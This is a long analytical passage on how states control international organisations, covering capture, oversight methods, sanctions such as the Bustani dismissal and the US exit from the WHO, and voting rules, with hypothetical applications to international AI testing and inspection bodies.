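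Most of the organisations work on aid, health, education or the environment, and few resemble an inspectorate. Lall's later study found that bodies whose work is easy for states to watch tend to be less independent. The finding is clear for bodies that help states negotiate agreements. For those that monitor compliance, the estimate is in the same direction but too imprecise to rely on.

### Capture without bad faith

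A technical body can end up serving a company's interests even if everyone involved is honest and nobody asks for a favour. Suppose three companies have trained ten frontier models between them, and four of the ten would fail a certain safety test. When an international body asks for data, the companies send the records they have completed, which cover five models. The companies finish records soonest for models that gave little trouble, so only one of the five is a model that would fail. The body reports a failure rate of 20%, which is accurate for the five models it has data on, but the rate across all ten is 40%.

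If this happens every year, each report will favor the companies. The reports will also look like sound science, because other experts who check the calculations will find them correct. Those experts would need the five missing records to notice the problem.

The small number of data holders makes this worse. A body that studies farming can replace one unhelpful farm with another, but if one of three AI companies stops cooperating, the body can't get equivalent records elsewhere. Staff who know this may avoid awkward requests because they want next year's report to be complete. Government testers who depend on developers for access to models have the same problem.

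### What the remedies close and what they leave open

Disclosure helps expose hidden channels of influence. The IMO's *List of Participants* shows, for example, that Belgium's adviser at one meeting came from the Royal Belgian Shipowners Association. Without such lists, nobody could have counted the industry seats. But disclosure doesn't remove those seats, and it fails when people may choose which affiliation to give. A useful register would cover each person's employers and funders over several years, though it wouldn't address shared training or reveal which records a company had left out.

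Recusal, in which people with a personal stake withdraw from a decision, stops an expert from voting on her own employer's product. A waiting period before taking an industry job similarly limits the influence of future employers. But an expert may already have shaped the agenda before she recuses herself. In a small field, strict recusal can also exclude most of the experts. If only 12 people understand a type of test and nine have worked for the companies concerned, only three can take part. One compromise is to let the nine answer questions in public while the other three write the conclusions.

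Somebody must also enforce such rules. Transparency International's *UN shipping agency climate goals at risk* proposes rules on how states appoint their IMO delegations and an ethics office with the power to investigate. The states would have to agree to these proposals, including those whose delegations they would restrict.

Pooled funding prevents donors from using earmarks to choose which projects go ahead. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their regular dues from 16% of the budget to half of its core budget by 2030–31. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, dues will cover 40% of the base budget of $4.2 billion in 2026–27. The share has risen partly because the budget was cut. The same dues would have covered about 32% of the $5.3 billion first planned.

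A large member can still threaten to leave the pool or not pay. The United States accounted for 75% of unpaid WHO dues for 2025. Pooling therefore protects better against donors who want a particular programme than against a state with good outside options. Limiting the share that any one member pays would help, though the others would then have to pay more.

Balanced membership prevents one group from outvoting the rest, and it can bring in questions that a narrower group would miss. Its effect depends on which traits are balanced. Ten members from ten countries may all have trained in the same subject, and members from different subjects may all rely on data from the same three companies. The same question applies to the industry members and donors of the UN AI Panel. Too much attention to balance can also lead experts to act as representatives who bargain over findings instead of judging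 them.

None of these remedies gives a body data that a company has withheld. However, a body can test models that developers have published for download without asking anyone. Those models are usually somewhat less capable than the leading ones, but testing them would at least let the body check whether companies' figures look plausible.

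## The controls states keep: selection, mandates, monitoring and sanctions

Disclosure, recusal and pooled funding are remedies for capture. States also have more general controls, which can work on a lazy or headstrong agent as well as a captured one. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) lists staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts. Sanctions belong on the list too, because monitoring achieves little if an agent that fails faces no consequences.

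### Before the work starts

States first choose who will lead the body. A well-chosen leader needs less watching, and selection matters most where states have given up the right to issue orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids the director-general and inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to take instructions from any government. The member states together appoint the director-general, who appoints the staff.

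A group of states can't easily pick an ally, because a candidate whose views are close to one government's may be far from another's. Instead, they often share out the posts. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) elected its 30-member bureau in 2002, delegates argued about how to divide the seats between and within six regions, according to the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003). Sharing posts by region reassures governments that nobody has taken control of the body, but it does little to ensure that the people elected share the members' goals.

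States also choose how specific to make the mandate. Hall and Miler (2008) cite research on legislators who write more specific laws when they doubt that an agency will follow their wishes. If a mandate requires an AI testing agency to run 40 listed tests on every model above a certain size, anyone with the agency's records can check whether it did. If the mandate only requires the agency to test "models that may be dangerous", the agency can adapt its tests as the technology changes, but outsiders will struggle to judge whether it chose them carefully. A state that grants more discretion should therefore expect to spend more on monitoring.

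Finally, states can appoint a leader for a fixed term. The term protects the leader until it ends, when states can choose a replacement without having to prove anything. The OPCW's director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. The prospect of a second term makes the leader more responsive to governments. This encourages good work when governments want it, but it also makes the leader more likely to do one of them a favour.

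### While the work goes on

Reports are the cheapest form of monitoring, but the agent writes them and can make its own work look good. An audit costs more, but the auditor has less reason to make the agent look good. States can also require their approval before a body publishes its output, as governments do line by line with the IPCC's summaries.

Approval can stop a bad report, which an audit a year later can't do, but it is slow. At the 2002 session, governments agreed to two rounds of government and expert review for new guidance on counting greenhouse gases, each lasting at least eight weeks, though some wanted ten weeks. One official warned that requiring formal approval of the first chapter, instead of a lighter procedure called acceptance, would have considerable financial implications.

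States can also use a second body as a check. In *Controlling International Organisations*, da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht treat courts and parliaments as a type of control separate from monitoring and reporting. In technical work, the second body might be another laboratory with the same access that repeats some of the tests.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. In a fire alarm system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, and it steps in when they do. The paper argues that relying on alarms was a sensible choice, since it took less of Congress's time and dealt with violations that somebody cared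 about, and that critics who saw few patrols were wrong to conclude that Congress was neglecting oversight.

Suppose the manager of the block of flats makes 100 spending decisions a year and ten are bad. Residents can notice six of these, such as a badly mended tap, but not the other four, which are padded invoices. The owners could pay an auditor £50 per decision to check 20 at random. Or they could ask residents to complain and pay the auditor £50 to look into each complaint. If residents report all six problems they can see and also make six unfounded complaints, the results are as follows.

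| | Patrol (20 random checks) | Alarm (12 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owners | £1,000 | £600 |
| Cost to residents | None | Time spent noticing and complaining |
| Bad decisions found, on average | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Padded invoices found, on average | 0.8 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The alarm finds three times as many bad decisions for less money, partly because residents do some of the work for free. But it never finds a padded invoice, while the patrol has about a 60% chance of finding at least one. A manager who knows this can take great care with the taps while cheating on the invoices.

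Even infrequent checks can deter a contractor from cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose he gains £200 by padding an invoice and must repay it if caught. With a one-in-five chance of a check, he keeps the money four times out of five, for an average gain of £160. A penalty of more than £800 on top of repayment would therefore make cheating unprofitable on average. States have trouble using this method because they can rarely penalise the staff responsible.

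Alarms also depend on who has the knowledge and resources to complain. A company with lawyers in Geneva will notice a decision that hurts it and know where to object, but a farmer whose land was flooded by a development project may not know which organisation paid for the project. Somebody also has to respond to the complaint, and Hall and Miler point out that researchers know much less about when individual legislators step in than about the procedures that alert them.

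Complaints about an AI testing agency would probably be one-sided as well as incomplete. A developer whose model fails a test unfairly will find out immediately and protest. If a dangerous model passes because the test was too easy, nobody outside the agency may know until someone misuses the model. An agency that hears only from developers would learn that it can avoid trouble by being lenient. States would need routine checks to correct this, for example by having outside experts rerun a random sample of the agency's tests.

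Patrols can fail too, because an inspector may not recognise bad work. An auditor who checks that a laboratory ran all 40 tests may not realise that the tests are three years out of date. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one of 100 tests is badly flawed, an inspector who reruns 20 at random has an 80% chance of not picking it.

Judging whether legislators keep control when they delegate requires knowing what they can learn through oversight. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two opposite conclusions that scholars have drawn about delegation, neither of which follows without that knowledge. One group expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating amounts to giving up power. The other sees how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough.

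### Did controls change the World Bank?

The World Bank's environmental record is the best-known test of these controls on an international body. In the 1980s, campaigners accused the bank of financing projects that destroyed forests and displaced people, including a road and settlement programme in the Brazilian Amazon. They complained to the US Congress, which helps fund the bank's loans to poor countries. Their complaints served as a fire alarm, but the chain of delegation was long, and Congress could influence the bank's staff only through the US Treasury and the bank's board.

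The bank set up a central environment department in 1987 and began requiring environmental assessments of projects in 1989. In 1993 it created an Inspection Panel, which takes complaints from people who say a project has harmed them because the bank broke its own rules. These reforms changed who worked at the bank, which steps a loan had to go through and who could report problems.

Nielson and Tierney examined several such reforms alongside the bank's lending from 1980 to 2000. They treated the loans as evidence of the bank's behaviour. If the bank had drifted from what its members wanted and the reforms restored some of their control, the mix of loans should have moved toward environmental aims. They argue that the bank did drift, and that member states can rein in an errant organisation through selection, monitoring, procedures and contracts.

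Loans are better evidence than new departments, which a bank can set up for show. But lending might have changed somewhat without the reforms, because borrowing governments also became more interested in the environment in these years. A loan's stated purpose is also a poor guide to its results. If the number of environmental loans rose from five in 100 to fifteen, some of the extra ten might be the same kind of irrigation project as before, with a chapter on wildlife added to the plans.

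Tamar Gutner, a political scientist, objected in 2005 that states had given the bank conflicting tasks. They wanted it to lend money for growth and to protect the environment, but careful environmental work makes lending slower and more expensive. If she is right, much of the gap between the bank's policies and its results came from its instructions, and it could not have followed them all however closely anyone monitored it.

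Gutner also questioned how new the model was and criticised the methods and data. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005), where they clarified what they saw as their contribution and offered ways to answer her research questions. They noted that she too considered principal-agent theory the most promising approach to international organisations, so the dispute was about how to use it.

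Both explanations could be partly right. Staff who have to get a loan through an environmental review will probably change which loans they propose, even if they remain under pressure to lend quickly and neglect the environment once the loan is paid out. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare the environmental results of similar projects before and after the reforms. If states tightened monitoring and results didn't improve, that would support Gutner's explanation, and the remedy would be for states to decide which task comes first.

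### After the work: the choice of sanction

States that are unhappy with a body can cut its budget, decline to renew its leader's contract, rewrite its mandate, give the task to another body or leave. The more precise controls usually require other states to agree. A new mandate can correct exactly what went wrong, but the members have to negotiate it. Moving a task also requires agreement, as well as another body that can do the job. A government can withhold its own money or leave without others' agreement, but this also damages work it was happy with.

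Replacing a leader is more selective than cutting a budget. In April 2002, governments replaced the heads of two technical bodies within four days, one by ending a contract early and the other by choosing someone else when a term expired.

### José Bustani at the chemical weapons organisation

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before his first term ended. His second term was due to run until May 2005.

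By January 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed as head of the OPCW. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington blamed him for financial mismanagement that had left the OPCW able to carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Washington also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, and of offering his inspectors for work in Iraq despite member states' objections. Bustani replied that inspections had fallen because of "chronic underfunding", including a 2001 budget that he said the United States had imposed.

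If most members had objected to the Iraq offer and Bustani knew it, the offer would have been slippage. Bustani gave another explanation for his removal. He had been working to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. In 2013 he told an interviewer that these plans "caused an uproar in Washington", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. The article also quotes John Bolton, then a senior US official, as saying he had tried to persuade Bustani to spare the organisation a vote.

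The United States asked Brazil to arrange the departure of José Bustani, the Brazilian director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and then asked him to resign. On 21 March 2002 it put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's executive council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus voted against.

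The 48 votes came from slightly under half of the states taking part, but they were easily enough for a two-thirds majority because abstentions didn't count. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some of the 48 may have voted to save the organisation's finances, so the vote alone can't show how many thought he had done his job badly.

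Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), the tribunal held that ending an official's contract early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. It found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague, and noted that he had received no hearing before an impartial body. It wrote that letting states dismiss a head at their "unfettered discretion" would leave officials vulnerable to pressure and political change. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure.

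The tribunal set the dismissal aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor was already in place. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned until May 2005, less any sums he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

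The ruling made early dismissal more expensive but did not prevent it. It cost the OPCW about three years of one official's pay, which a government that contributes 22% of the budget could easily cover. The judgment gives a future director-general who is thinking of defying a large contributor some financial protection, but little job security.

### Robert Watson at the climate panel

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had chaired the IPCC for five years when his term came up. In February 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo that included the question, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" CBS News reported that an environmental group obtained the memo through a freedom of information request. ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, that it had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on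 the post.

The United States did not renominate Watson as chair of the climate panel, and on 2 April 2002 it endorsed Rajendra Pachauri, an energy economist nominated by India. The U.S. Department of State's *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (2002) presents Pachauri as potentially the first chair from a developing country. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) says the administration acted on the fossil fuel industry's advice. Delegates told the magazine that the United States also wanted better relations with India, and that the panel would have less influence in US politics without an American chair.

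Most European and other industrialised countries supported Watson, while Japan and developing countries joined the United States in supporting Pachauri. Britain proposed at the last minute that the two men share the post, but India and other developing countries didn't like the idea. On 19 April Pachauri received 76 votes, Watson 49 and José Goldemberg, a third candidate, seven. One vote was invalid.

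Pachauri received 76 votes and needed 67, so he would have won without the American one. The United States may have influenced other states, but the secret ballot made it hard to punish them for voting the other way, and many developing countries had their own reason to want a chair from a developing country. The memo shows that someone in or near the industry sought Watson's removal and had a channel to the White House, but not that the industry controlled the governments that voted for Pachauri.

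Watson had no case to take to a tribunal because his term had ended. Delegates complained that the election rules were unclear, and the panel decided to write proper ones well before the next election. The British government, which had backed him strongly, told Parliament six days later that the panel would be in good hands (Hansard, 2002).

Replacing the chair did little to soften the panel's message, if that was the aim. Pachauri told Physics Today that the world needed "to go far beyond" the emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the United States had rejected. In 2007 the panel expressed more confidence than it had under Watson that humans were causing most of the recent warming. Hundreds of scientists write its assessments, so a new chair changes the management much more than the findings. Control over the choice of authors would probably matter more.

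### When states regain control

Eugénia da Conceição-Heldt, who later led the study of slack at 16 UN institutions, studied how states can regain control after slack occurs. Her *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) compares the European Commission, the European Union's executive, during the eurozone crisis in 2015 with the WHO in the 1990s. She finds that regaining control is easier when states monitor centrally, when the organisation isn't fragmented and when states can credibly threaten sanctions such as budget cuts.

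If many committees each see a small part of the work, none may notice a pattern. In a fragmented organisation, a new leader at headquarters may have little power over the offices that caused the trouble. The WHO's region for the Americas, for instance, still has its own governing body and budget. A threat to cut funds is credible only if states can do without some of the work for a while, which is difficult when they rely on the body for outbreak warnings.

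Two cases can't show how much each of the three conditions matters, especially because the Commission and the WHO differ in many other ways. The findings also cover only slack that states have already discovered.

### Leaving

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The US government says the exit took effect a year later, but the WHO disagrees. The WHO's constitution has no provision for members to leave, but in 1948 the United States reserved a right to withdraw on a year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current year. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million and quotes the State Department as refusing to pay before leaving. Just Security gives a lower figure, at least $133 million.

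In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its debt remains unpaid, a decision that treats the country as a member. Seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The WHO listed them as inactive, and they came back a few years later by paying a fraction of what they owed. The Assembly was just as cautious when Argentina also announced its departure. It took note of the message and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

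The legal uncertainty did not protect the WHO's budget. The United States had provided about a fifth of its operating funds, and the WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, or $1.1 billion. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts* reports the effects on staffing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regular staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | 7,283 (projected for June 2026) |
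| Consultants and other non-staff, in full-time posts | 7,582 (2024) | 5,844 (2025) |
| Funding gap for 2026–27 | $1.7 billion | about $630 million |

Geneva headquarters and shared services were due to shrink by 29%. About half of the departures came through retirements, expiring contracts and other alternatives to forced dismissal. The remaining members made up some of the money by raising their dues by 20%, which was expected to bring in $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Over the two-year budget, the increase would cover about a sixth of the amount cut.

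These figures probably overstate the effect of one country's exit, because other donors were cutting too. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a draft German budget that reduces money for global health and crisis preparedness while raising WHO dues only slightly. Nobody has cleanly separated the American share of the job losses from the rest.

The US exit from the WHO was a severe but poorly targeted sanction. US officials had mainly criticised how the WHO handled the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the cuts affected work across the organisation. *How will layoffs at WHO impact the fight against air pollution?* (Dikanska, 2026) examines one field unrelated to that complaint. Shrinking the WHO also does not necessarily make it more obedient. The Assembly has begun a process to reform global health bodies, and a government that stays away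 will have little say in it.

The threat to leave is often more useful to a state than leaving. At the OPCW, other governments knew that the United States might withhold its dues, and the United States got the vote it wanted while remaining a member. Once a state has left, the others have less reason to make concessions to it, unless they think it might return.

In January 2026 the United States extended its withdrawals to 66 more bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, and says they operate contrary to American interests. Withdrawing from the UN bodies means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes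 the IPCC. The United States helped choose the panel's chair in 2002 and has now given up its part in choosing the next one.

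## Why control weakens when many states share it, and when it defeats its purpose

A single government can cut an agent's budget or rewrite its mandate as soon as it is unhappy, but a group of governments has to agree first. The more governments that must agree, the more an agent can do against the wishes of most of them.

### How voting rules protect an agent

Suppose five states set up an agency to decide how much testing AI models need before release, on a scale from 0 to 1. The states want 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each prefers whichever standard is closer to its own figure. The agency's choice stands unless enough states vote for the same replacement.

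If three votes can overturn the choice, only 0.5 is safe. At 0.6, the states at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would prefer 0.5, and they have the votes to move the standard there. At 0.4, the states at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would do the same. At 0.5, two states want a stricter standard and two want a looser one, so neither side has enough votes to change it.

If it takes four votes to change the standard, any standard from 0.3 to 0.7 is safe from being overturned. At 0.7, only three states want a looser standard. Above 0.7, the state at 0.7 joins them, and the four can lower it. The same reasoning from the other end gives the lower limit of 0.3.

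Under unanimity, the states cannot overturn any decision from 0.1 to 0.9, because the state at 0.1 will block any increase and the state at 0.9 will block any decrease. An agency that wants 0.8 will therefore set 0.5 if three votes can overturn its decision, 0.7 if it takes four, and 0.8 under unanimity.

States often choose demanding voting rules to protect themselves from one another. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018), in *Unintended Agency Problems*, argue that these protections later make it hard for states to control the body they created. In the example, the state at 0.1 might insist on unanimity because it fears that a majority will impose 0.5. The agency then sets 0.8, which is much further from what that state wants. The mistake is then hard to repair, because the states at 0.7 and 0.9 prefer 0.8 to 0.5 and have no reason to change the voting rule.

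Bradford and colleagues find the same problem in other parts of the founding bargain. Each state asks for posts for its own nationals, so the body ends up with staff from many countries who develop an international outlook. Each state also wants its favourite subject on the agenda, and the resulting broad mandate lets staff choose their own priorities.

The safe range also depends on how far apart the states are. If the five wanted 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, an agency under unanimity could safely choose only between 0.4 and 0.6. Mark Copelovitch, a political scientist whom Bradford and colleagues cite, found that the IMF lends more when its five most powerful shareholders are most divided. This fits the example, although larger loans could also come from the shareholders agreeing to support each other's favoured borrowers.

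Now suppose the state at 0.3 pays a large share of the agency's budget and can withdraw that money without anyone's approval. The state will withdraw it if the standard is more than 0.2 away from what it wants, so the agency has to set the standard between 0.1 and 0.5 to keep the money.

| Votes needed to overturn the agency | Safe range | Safe range with the funding threat | What an agency that wants 0.8 will set, without and with the threat |
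|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 only | 0.5 only | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.7, then 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8, then 0.5 |

The threat matters most when decisions must be unanimous. When the other states find it hard to agree, the one state that doesn't need their agreement becomes more important, apart from any informal influence it has.

If the funder will accept only 0.2 to 0.4, an agency that answers to a simple majority has no safe choice. It loses the funder's money at 0.5, and the majority will overturn anything lower.

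A funder will tolerate more from a body if cutting its funding would damage work the funder values. Bradford and colleagues give the example of France, which strongly supports the European Union's farm policy.

Sharing control also affects how closely anybody watches the agent. Suppose an audit costs £30,000 and is worth £10,000 to each of the five states. It is worth £50,000 to them together, but no state will pay for it alone, and each would rather the others paid. States or donors with separate contracts can instead demand too much reporting. If five donors each require 12 days of reporting a year, the same small team spends 60 working days on it, even if one report would have served them all.

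### When the agent is several agents

Many organisations are less united than the agency described so far, which was a single body with a single aim. Suppose the block of flats has three staircases, and the four owners on each staircase elect their own caretaker. One caretaker ignores the building's fire policy and spends his time mending his neighbours' taps. The annual meeting can dismiss the manager but not the caretaker. Only the four owners who elected him can do that, and they are very happy with his work.

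Graham (2014) argues in *International organizations as collective agents* that this kind of fragmentation makes a body less faithful to its mandate because it weakens oversight, staff selection and sanctions. Graham's case study is the WHO's attempt to improve health systems between 1982 and 2008.

The WHO has six regional offices, and their directors answer mainly to the governments of their own region. Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, traces this to a health bureau for the Americas that had existed since 1902. The bureau's members made up 20 of the 51 delegations at the WHO's founding conference and refused to let the new organisation absorb it. The other regions then copied its independence. Under the WHO's constitution, the central Executive Board appoints regional directors in agreement with the region's governments, but in practice those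 governments chose a director and the board confirmed the choice.

This arrangement weakens each of the controls that Graham lists. All the WHO's members elect the director-general, with one vote per country (KEI, *WHO Director-General elections*), but they have no comparable vote on a regional director. Information about work in individual countries reaches headquarters through the regions. If members cut the WHO's general budget because one region has performed badly, the other five may suffer too.

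Attempts to strengthen headquarters have sometimes had the opposite effect. In the 1970s the director-general, Halfdan Mahler, wanted countries to move money from expensive hospitals to basic community care. He needed the regional directors' cooperation, so he gave them control of their budgets and most of their staff. They kept the new powers but did little to carry out the policy. In 1987 Mahler complained that decentralisation was too often treated as "a blank cheque for pocket money". The United States and Guyana proposed giving the director-general a say in choosing regional directors, but the Executive Board couldn't agree. When Gro Harlem Brundtland later tried to introduce a single budget, some regions, including Africa, carried on much as before.

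The problem continues at WHO, which often operates as seven semi-independent entities, according to Think Global Health's *Reforming WHO*. Health Policy Watch's *No Agreement on How to Address WHO Regional Election Differences* reports that the board could not agree on whether the regions should use similar procedures to nominate their directors.

It is less clear that the regional directors were slacking. Many governments endorsed Mahler's policy in the World Health Assembly, then asked their regional office for help that had little to do with it. A director who agreed was obeying a smaller group of principals while disobeying a larger group that included them. Graham's study judges behavior against the WHO's global mandate, and by that standard the director was unfaithful. But the governments had given both sets of instructions, and some governments benefited from both.

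The WHO is also an extreme case, as Hanrieder acknowledges, so it shows how badly fragmentation can damage central control but not how much damage to expect in a typical organisation.

### Does more control mean less slack?

A safe range shows how far an agent could go without being overruled, but the agent may not want to go that far. For example, an agency that prefers 0.5 will set 0.5 under any voting rule. Jankauskas and colleagues therefore measured control and staff behaviour separately in eight organisations.

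Jankauskas (2021), in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, gives the details. The control score runs from 0 to 6 and covers:

- whether evaluators and outside oversight advisers report to member states or to the organisation's head;
- how often the governing body meets;
- whether members have a say in senior appointments;
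- the share of professional staff who come from the five main donor countries;
- how easily the governing body can vote for a sanction;
- the share of the budget that donors have earmarked.

The second score measures administrative style, the informal routines that guide how staff work. It also runs from 0 to 6 and draws on 131 interviews with staff. Organisations score highly if their staff regularly raise new issues, seek outside support for their own proposals, find out what members want, draft texts to get past political objections, use their formal powers strategically and promote their own policies. Jankauskas calls high-scoring staff entrepreneurial and low-scoring staff servant-like.

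| Organisation | Control by members | Entrepreneurial style |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| International Organization for Migration | 3.7 | 4 |
| International Labour Organization | 2.8 | 1 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| World Health Organization | 2.4 | 3 |
| UN refugee agency | 2.4 | 6 |
| UN Environment Programme | 2.3 | 5 |
| NATO | 2.1 | 1.5 |

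The correlation between the control scores and the style scores is about 0.3, and it drops to about zero without the IMF. If control made staff more obedient, the correlation should be negative. Eight organisations are too few to draw a firm conclusion from either figure, but neither shows the expected pattern.

The IMF and NATO least fit the usual assumption that tighter control by member states makes staff less independent. The IMF's executive board meets several times a week, and its managing director has to consult member states before appointing senior staff. Yet one official said in an interview that staff sometimes deliberately deliver papers on major issues late, so that the board has to follow the management's approach in an emergency. NATO's secretary-general picks his own team and the organisation has no central evaluation unit, but its staff mostly wait for member countries to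 make requests.

These scores are imperfect evidence about slack. An entrepreneurial staff may be doing what members want, and a faithful agent would also try to find out what they want. The control score also leaves out how much authority members have granted. NATO gets no points for its voting rule because it decides by consensus, which makes it hard for members to punish staff. But consensus also means that staff can do very little without every member's agreement, so they may be modest because they have few opportunities to be entrepreneurial. The IMF's members may have tightened their control because the staff were already entrepreneurial.

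So the study gives good reason not to infer how staff behave from the controls on them. It is much weaker evidence that the controls have no effect, because nobody knows how the IMF's staff would behave if the board met only twice a year.

Jankauskas concludes that trusting an agent can sometimes take fewer resources than controlling it and work equally well. In the thesis's example, the World Food Programme, managers try to balance the members' competing wishes, and members rely more on informal control. States would find it harder to trust a new body because it has no record to judge. They could supervise it closely at first and relax this later, but a demanding voting rule may make it difficult to either tighten or loosen supervision.

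### Bodies that are useful because states cannot steer them

Some agents are valuable only if states leave them alone. A trustee is an agent that states choose for its independence and expect to decide by its own judgement. Giandomenico Majone made the case for treating the European Commission this way in 2001, and Karen Alter did so for international courts in 2008. Applied to an inspectorate that checks limits on AI developers, the argument goes roughly like this:

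1. A government wants other governments to believe that its developers are keeping to an agreed limit.
2. The others won't take its word for it, because it would have a reason to say the same thing if its developers were cheating.
3. They will believe an inspectorate only if they expect it to report any cheating it finds.
4. If the government can steer the inspectorate, they will expect it to suppress bad findings when the stakes are high.
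5. Steering therefore makes the inspectorate's reports worthless, including to the government that wanted to be believed.

Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that a country's developers have broken the limit. An independent inspectorate would catch 90% of violations and never make a false accusation. After a clean report, the chance of a violation falls to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the country can suppress half of the bad findings, a clean report reduces the chance only to 19%. If it can suppress all of them, the chance stays at 30% and the inspections give other governments no reassurance. The power to suppress findings hurts the country even if its developers are honest and it has never used that power, because other governments cannot know that.

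The usual reply is that no trustee is completely free, because states still make appointments, provide funding and can leave. For example, governments dismissed José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons organisation, and the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

The European Court of Justice has had more freedom than either. It used treaty language that Bradford and colleagues call "scant and cryptic" to give practical force to EU citizens' right to live and work in other member states. They also cite Rachel Cichowski's research on social and environmental cases, in which the court agreed with the Commission more than 90% of the time and often ignored what other governments urged. But Britain eventually voted to leave the EU, partly because the EU's powers had steadily grown.

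The reply shows that trustees have limits, which does not make them ordinary agents. Leaving the EU did not let Britain rewrite a judgment it disliked. The argument for trustees requires only that states cannot change a particular finding, and states can keep other controls without losing much credibility.

The power to dismiss an inspector midway through her work threatens her independence more than the power to help choose her before inspections begin, because by then a government knows which findings it wants to stop. Think Global Health proposes a single term of five or seven years for the WHO's director-general, which would preserve governments' control over the appointment but remove the director-general's incentive to please them in the hope of a second term.

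An inspector's credibility also depends on who must agree to dismiss her. If one government can do it alone, nobody will trust her reports on that government. If dismissal also needs its rivals' votes, they know the government can't silence her alone. High voting thresholds therefore make a trustee believable, but they also protect a wayward agency, and states can't get the credibility without that risk.

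Independence may not be enough for a trustee that can't enforce its decisions. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026) notes that the WHO has never had enforcement powers, and that its authority rests on member states believing it acts in their collective interest. If such a body is independent of every government but doesn't explain its decisions, states could stop believing this, and it would then have little authority left.

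### Competence against control

The trustee argument concerns credibility, but control can also reduce an agent's ability to do the work. In *Competence versus control*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) describe a dilemma for any government that works through others. The government struggles to control competent agents because it depends on their skills, but controlling them tightly makes them less competent.

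They consider this a problem of power, which is more basic than the problem of information that principal-agent theory usually studies. Suppose the manager of the block of flats is worth £10,000 a year to the owners, and the best available replacement is worth £4,000. He can overcharge them by almost £6,000 before they would gain by dismissing him, even if they see every invoice. If he learns to repair the lift and becomes worth £13,000, he can overcharge by almost £9,000. A better audit won't help, because the owners already know what he is doing. They need a better replacement, and one worth £12,000 would reduce the possible overcharge to £1,000.

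States that rely on one technical body are in a similar position. They might reduce its power over them by keeping some expertise at home or funding a second body, but both are expensive, and a specialised field may not have enough people for two good teams.

Control can reduce an agent's competence. An agent that expects little influence over a decision has little reason to study it, as in the model of the capped agent. Staff who need permission for each step react slowly, and good specialists may prefer to work somewhere that uses their judgement. Control can also take up time. In its early years, the European Environment Agency repeatedly argued with the Commission over its direction, which complicated its work.

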